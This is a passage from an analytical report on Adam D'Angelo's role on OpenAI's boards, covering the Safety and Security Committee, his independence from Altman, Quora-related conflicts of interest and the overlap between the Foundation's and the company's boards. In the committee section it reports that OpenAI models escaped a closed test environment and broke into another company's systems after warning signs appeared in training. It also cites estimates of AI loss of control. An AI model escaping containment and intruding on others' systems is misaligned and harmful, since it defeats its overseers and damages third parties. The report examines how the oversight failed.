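### The Safety and Security Committee

D'Angelo's place on the Safety and Security Committee is what most distinguishes his position from an ordinary director's. He and Seligman are the only directors who have served on it since it began. OpenAI formed the committee on May 28, 2024, with Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman as the other directors, and five of the company's technical and policy experts (OpenAI, 2024). At first it could only make recommendations. Nakasone joined in June and Kolter in August, when OpenAI again named D'Angelo as a member (OpenAI, 2024).

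The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. Afterwards the board made it an oversight committee of four directors: Kolter as chair, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee. The committee and the full board could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

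The evidence that D'Angelo has stayed on the committee is good but not perfect. OpenAI's announcements named him three times in 2024, but its later structure page names only the chair. Inside Philanthropy still listed him as a member in June 2026. That article was written with help from AI, so it would be weak evidence alone, but it fits a remark in Fortune (2025) that the committee had three members besides Kolter, all OpenAI directors.

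The attorneys general made the committee harder to weaken. It must remain part of the Foundation, and OpenAI must tell California before making any material change to the committee's authority. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The California Attorney General's agreement also gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The details are in a contract between the Foundation and the company, and in a board resolution of September 15, 2024, which Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish.

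Kolter understated these powers when he told Fortune that the committee could "request delays" of releases and that the agreements largely confirmed the authority it already had. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. The only specific committee work OpenAI described in 2024 was a review of the safety tests for the o1 model, which OpenAI released.

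The committee may also lack the time to use its powers well. Not For Private Gain argued that part-time directors cannot oversee thousands of employees at the frontier of a fast-moving technology without full-time staff and outside experts. This argument applies to D'Angelo, who ran Quora until November 2026.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least one other company's systems. Not For Private Gain (2026) called this the "most significant test yet" of the new governance regime and traced the problem to behaviour that had appeared in training two months earlier. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed several warning signs.

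The committee's power to stop a release was of little use here because the models did the damage during testing. Its other job, overseeing how OpenAI develops its models, was the one that mattered. It is unclear whether anyone told D'Angelo and his colleagues about the warning signs. Either they knew and failed to get the company to act in time, or the company was not giving its overseers the information they needed.

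The committee's response is just as hard to judge. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, the committee has the final say on new models such as Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. So it presumably allowed that release about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. It may have had good reasons, but Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views.

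Christiano has been more open about the risks. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable, and that developers should slow down if necessary. He was also encouraged that the committee's other members were taking these issues seriously. That presumably includes D'Angelo, but Christiano was a newcomer being courteous to his colleagues, and he published the statement on the day OpenAI announced his appointment. He wants outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify.

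*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states, including California. It argues that talk of "rogue" agents distracts from the decisions of the people in charge. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. A year earlier, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had agreed not to oppose the restructuring, partly because of the powers OpenAI promised to D'Angelo's committee.

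## How independent are D'Angelo and the rest of the board?

In June 2026 OpenAI listed every director except Altman as independent, D'Angelo included. The label shows only that he is not an OpenAI executive. His vote to dismiss Altman is better evidence of independence from Altman than any other current director has given, but it is three years old. He is not independent of outside business interests, since Quora buys from OpenAI and competes with it. Like eight of his ten colleagues on the Foundation's board, he also sits on the board of the company that the Foundation is supposed to control.

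### Independence from Altman

Altman and D'Angelo had business ties before OpenAI existed. In 2014 Y Combinator, a start-up investment firm that Altman then ran, invested in Quora's latest funding round and admitted the company to its summer programme. Y Combinator had never backed a company at such a late stage. In *Quora in the next YC batch*, Altman called the investment an experiment and wrote that "Adam D'Angelo is awesome". D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board in 2018.

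This history makes D'Angelo's vote in November 2023 more impressive. He voted to remove Sam Altman, who had backed Quora and praised D'Angelo in public, even though OpenAI supplied Quora with AI models.

His record since then is harder to interpret. He has served on the board with Altman since March 2024, when he probably voted to endorse him, and no public criticism of Altman by him has surfaced. But directors rarely air their disagreements, so his silence doesn't show whether he challenges Altman in board meetings. He also learned in 2023 that firing Altman could drive away nearly all of OpenAI's staff, so he might still have doubts about Altman but never act on them.

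The other directors have had no comparable public test. Altman proposed Taylor, and the interim board chose Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman. The six other current outside directors, who make up most of the people who would judge Altman, all joined while he had a vote on the board. This doesn't make them his allies, since chief executives often help to recruit directors and his was one vote among several.

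Even a director who owes Altman nothing depends on him for information. McCauley testified that OpenAI's nonprofit structure needed its leaders to keep the board informed, and that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported. The board still has this problem. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's own rules for assessing dangerous models, staff recommend safeguards, but Altman or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision, but only if it has enough information to see a reason to. D'Angelo was on the board during the earlier failure, so he should know better than his colleagues when to ask for documents.

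### Quora as customer and competitor

D'Angelo's best-known conflict of interest comes from Poe. Poe subscribers pay Quora one fee to use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. Quora pays the developers for this use, so it is OpenAI's customer. It also competes with OpenAI for some subscribers, because people who can use OpenAI's models through Poe have less reason to pay for ChatGPT, and Poe lets them switch to a rival's model whenever they like.

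The overlap between Poe and OpenAI's products grew just before Altman's dismissal. Poe already let people build their own chatbots and had recently begun paying them for it. On November 6, 2023, OpenAI announced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that users could build, and a store for them. The board dismissed Altman eleven days later, and some observers guessed that D'Angelo was protecting Poe.

Most of the evidence is against this theory. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, long before OpenAI announced GPTs, and WilmerHale found that the prior board's public statement gave its reasons accurately. D'Angelo also needed three other votes, from people with no reported stake in Quora's success. However, the removal would have failed without him, and WilmerHale's finding about the board's shared reasons doesn't rule out that he also had a private one. The theory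 is unlikely, but people took it seriously because his conflict of interest was real, and that is a drawback of having him on the board.

D'Angelo argued in a 2024 interview with TechCrunch that OpenAI was not a competitor. He had a point, since Quora mainly resells access to other companies' models through Poe, and OpenAI earns money when Poe's users choose an OpenAI model. But a supplier and its reseller can still compete for the same customers, and D'Angelo had a reason to play down the rivalry. Quora has since made cuts to Poe, which should reduce the conflict of interest.

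OpenAI founders Brockman and Altman have given different impressions of how serious D'Angelo's conflict of interest was. According to WIRED, Brockman testified in May 2026 that he had favoured removing D'Angelo from the board or having him recuse himself from part of its business. In a public statement in late November 2023, Altman wrote that D'Angelo had always been clear about the conflict, had recused himself when appropriate, and had offered to leave the board if the others thought it necessary. Altman added that Quora was a large customer and that OpenAI found it useful to have a customer on the board.

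Neither D'Angelo nor Brockman is a neutral witness. D'Angelo had voted to remove Brockman from the board, and Brockman was testifying for a company whose defence included the claim that Altman had been treated unfairly.

Altman was returning to a company where D'Angelo was one of only three directors, so he had good reason to make peace. But his statement is the more useful of the two, because it is specific and he made it within days of demanding that everyone who had voted against him resign. The two accounts are compatible, since D'Angelo could have recused himself from some decisions while Brockman thought he should stay out of more.

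### What recusal can and cannot fix

Recusal is the usual remedy for a director with a competing interest. Delaware law allows disinterested directors to approve a transaction that benefits a colleague once he has disclosed his interest. Recusal would let the board keep D'Angelo, who has unusual experience as a buyer of AI models and as a director who served before ChatGPT. It works well for a single contract. If OpenAI negotiated a discount for Quora, D'Angelo could leave the room while the other directors decided.

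Recusal works badly when the conflict touches most of what a board does. OpenAI's prices, its release dates and its choice of which models to sell to other developers all affect Poe. A strict recusal rule would keep D'Angelo out of much of the Safety and Security Committee's work, because every decision to release or delay a model changes what Quora can sell, while a loose rule would let him vote on those decisions despite his interest. Recusal also doesn't change what he already knows about OpenAI's confidential plans, which matters because Quora does business with OpenAI's rivals.

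Outsiders cannot tell which kind of rule OpenAI applies to D'Angelo. When Christiano joined the board, the OpenAI Foundation disclosed that in his government job he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. OpenAI's announcements contain no comparable terms for D'Angelo.

D'Angelo's move to executive chair of Quora in November 2026 helps a little. John Peacock now runs the company day to day, so D'Angelo should have more time for OpenAI and less direct responsibility for Poe's prices and suppliers. But he is still an executive with a duty to act in Quora's interests. As a co-founder, he also presumably still owns a good deal of its stock, so he would gain from OpenAI decisions that benefit Poe.

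### The other directors' interests

Taylor's position is much like D'Angelo's. He runs Sierra, an AI start-up, while chairing both of OpenAI's boards. He promised to recuse himself "whenever there is a potential for overlap" between the two companies (Robison, 2024, *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he'll recuse himself*). Sierra has since become an official partner of OpenAI, so the two companies now do overlap. Ogunlesi's firm invests in infrastructure, which OpenAI needs in enormous quantities.

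Altman's interests are far larger. He owns no OpenAI stock, as Inside Philanthropy noted, but he holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a watchdog assessment from October 2026. At the trial, Molo questioned him about owning roughly a third of Helion, a nuclear-energy company that hopes to power OpenAI's data centres. SiliconANGLE (2026) put that stake at about $1.6 billion. This is awkward because Altman can profit when OpenAI overpays a supplier but has no shares that would lose value as a result. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to look into his dealings.

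D'Angelo may share one of these interests. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists him with Altman and Brockman as a shareholder in Cerebras, a maker of AI chips that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. The report cites documents from the Musk trial and calls the contract part of a pattern of "self-dealing". That charge goes too far in D'Angelo's case, because the report gives no figure for his holding and no evidence that he helped approve the contract. But if he does own the shares, he was badly placed to judge whether Altman's stake had influenced the deal. In that case he should have recused himself, though the discussion would then have lost the only director who had ever voted to dismiss Altman.

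The OpenAI Files, a 2025 dossier by two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, had already collected potential conflicts of this kind among Altman and the directors. Altman said in 2023 that a company as successful as OpenAI hoped to be would have dealings with much of the economy, and that it would disclose conflicts and let the board manage them. He has a fair point about the dealings, because a board with no ties to any AI customer, supplier or investor would know little about the business. His case for leaving conflicts to the board is weaker. A board can manage one director's conflict by relying on the others, but this gets harder as more of them have conflicts of their own, and the public has seen little of the promised disclosure.

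### Two boards with mostly the same members

Most of the people who hold the Foundation's power over OpenAI Group's board also sit on that board. In June 2026, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter could vote at OpenAI Group. Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July, which made it nine out of ten. Christiano joined only the Foundation's board in September, which made it nine out of eleven. The overlap therefore fell only from 88% in June to 82% in September.

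A majority of the Foundation's board is six votes. If Kolter and Christiano wanted the Foundation to overrule the company, they would have to persuade at least four people who also help run the company. D'Angelo would be an obvious person to ask, but he would be reviewing decisions he had taken part in as a director of OpenAI Group.

OpenAI says the overlap helps "avoid fragmented governance" and ensures that the mission and commercial success advance together. Taylor has argued that the structure keeps "mission-focused governance" at the centre. Their best argument is that a Foundation board with no presence at the company might know even less than the prior board, whose directors controlled the company on paper and still learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. But OpenAI already has another way to solve this problem, by letting Kolter and Christiano observe the company's board meetings.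 If this gives them enough information to oversee safety, it could do the same for D'Angelo and several others.

Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the deal with the attorneys general protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier plans. But she worries about directors who serve on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Even an honest director who spends most meetings on revenue, competitors and a stock market listing may come to see the mission in those terms.

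The watchdogs are harsher. The *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", and suggested that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move after the July break-in. The timing fits that reading, but the choice of Christiano fits it less well, since a company that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to pick someone who publishes estimates of how likely AI is to escape human control. The appointments of Vélez and Vince are better evidence for the critics. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Taylor said the two bankers' experience would be invaluable as OpenAI "serves more businesses and people around the world", and both received votes on both boards.

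Not For Private Gain's open letter of April 2025 urged the two attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in charge, arguing that its directors' legal duty to the mission set OpenAI apart from an ordinary company. The final deal kept that duty but left most of the directors with a second duty, to the company. The campaign's later complaints are therefore about how the directors will behave, and no longer about whether the nonprofit has formal control.

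Schizer, whom Musk's side had by then paid an estimated $300,000 to $375,000, told the jury that this kind of conflict had already cost the charity money. Piedmont Exedra reported that he said the nonprofit gave up significant value in both Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and the 2025 restructuring, without properly evaluating what it got in return. D'Angelo was a director both times, so the criticism applies to him, though nobody has shown what he said or asked for in either negotiation.

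Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, answered that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of the mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that it could have had more. His argument was stronger, because even an enormous stake can be smaller than a fair bargain would have produced. OpenAI's more relevant defence is that the Foundation's directors had independent financial advice on the restructuring. That advice would show whether they bargained hard for the charity, but it is not public.

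Some critics worry about investors instead. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, Fried (2026) objected that "mission" directors may own little or no stock, do not answer to investors and can sacrifice profits for humanity's benefit. He compared them to the independent directors who protected the social mission of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's after Unilever bought it, which he considers a spectacular failure. Although Aguilar and Bracy (2026) write as members of a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups, they also warned investors about undisclosed conflicts in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. They asked the SEC to pause OpenAI's listing or attach conditions to it until the company discloses its governance risks.

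Fried and the watchdogs disagree less than they seem to, because he describes what the directors have the power to do, while the watchdogs predict what people in their position will do. Investors cannot easily remove D'Angelo for putting safety ahead of profit, but that protection does little for the mission if he and his colleagues come to think like investors.

Anthropic has tried to separate the people who oversee the company from the people who direct it more fully than OpenAI has. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. However, Anthropic's founders helped to choose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". OpenAI is making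 a similar gamble with less separation between the two groups.

Even without the overlap, the Foundation would not be fully independent, because almost all of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI Group and its charitable plans depend on the company's value. Even Kolter and Christiano, who have no vote at the company, oversee a charity that will have less to give away if they slow OpenAI down. Selling some of the stake would reduce this pressure. Aguilar and Bracy pointed out that the Foundation could sell all of it and still choose the company's directors.
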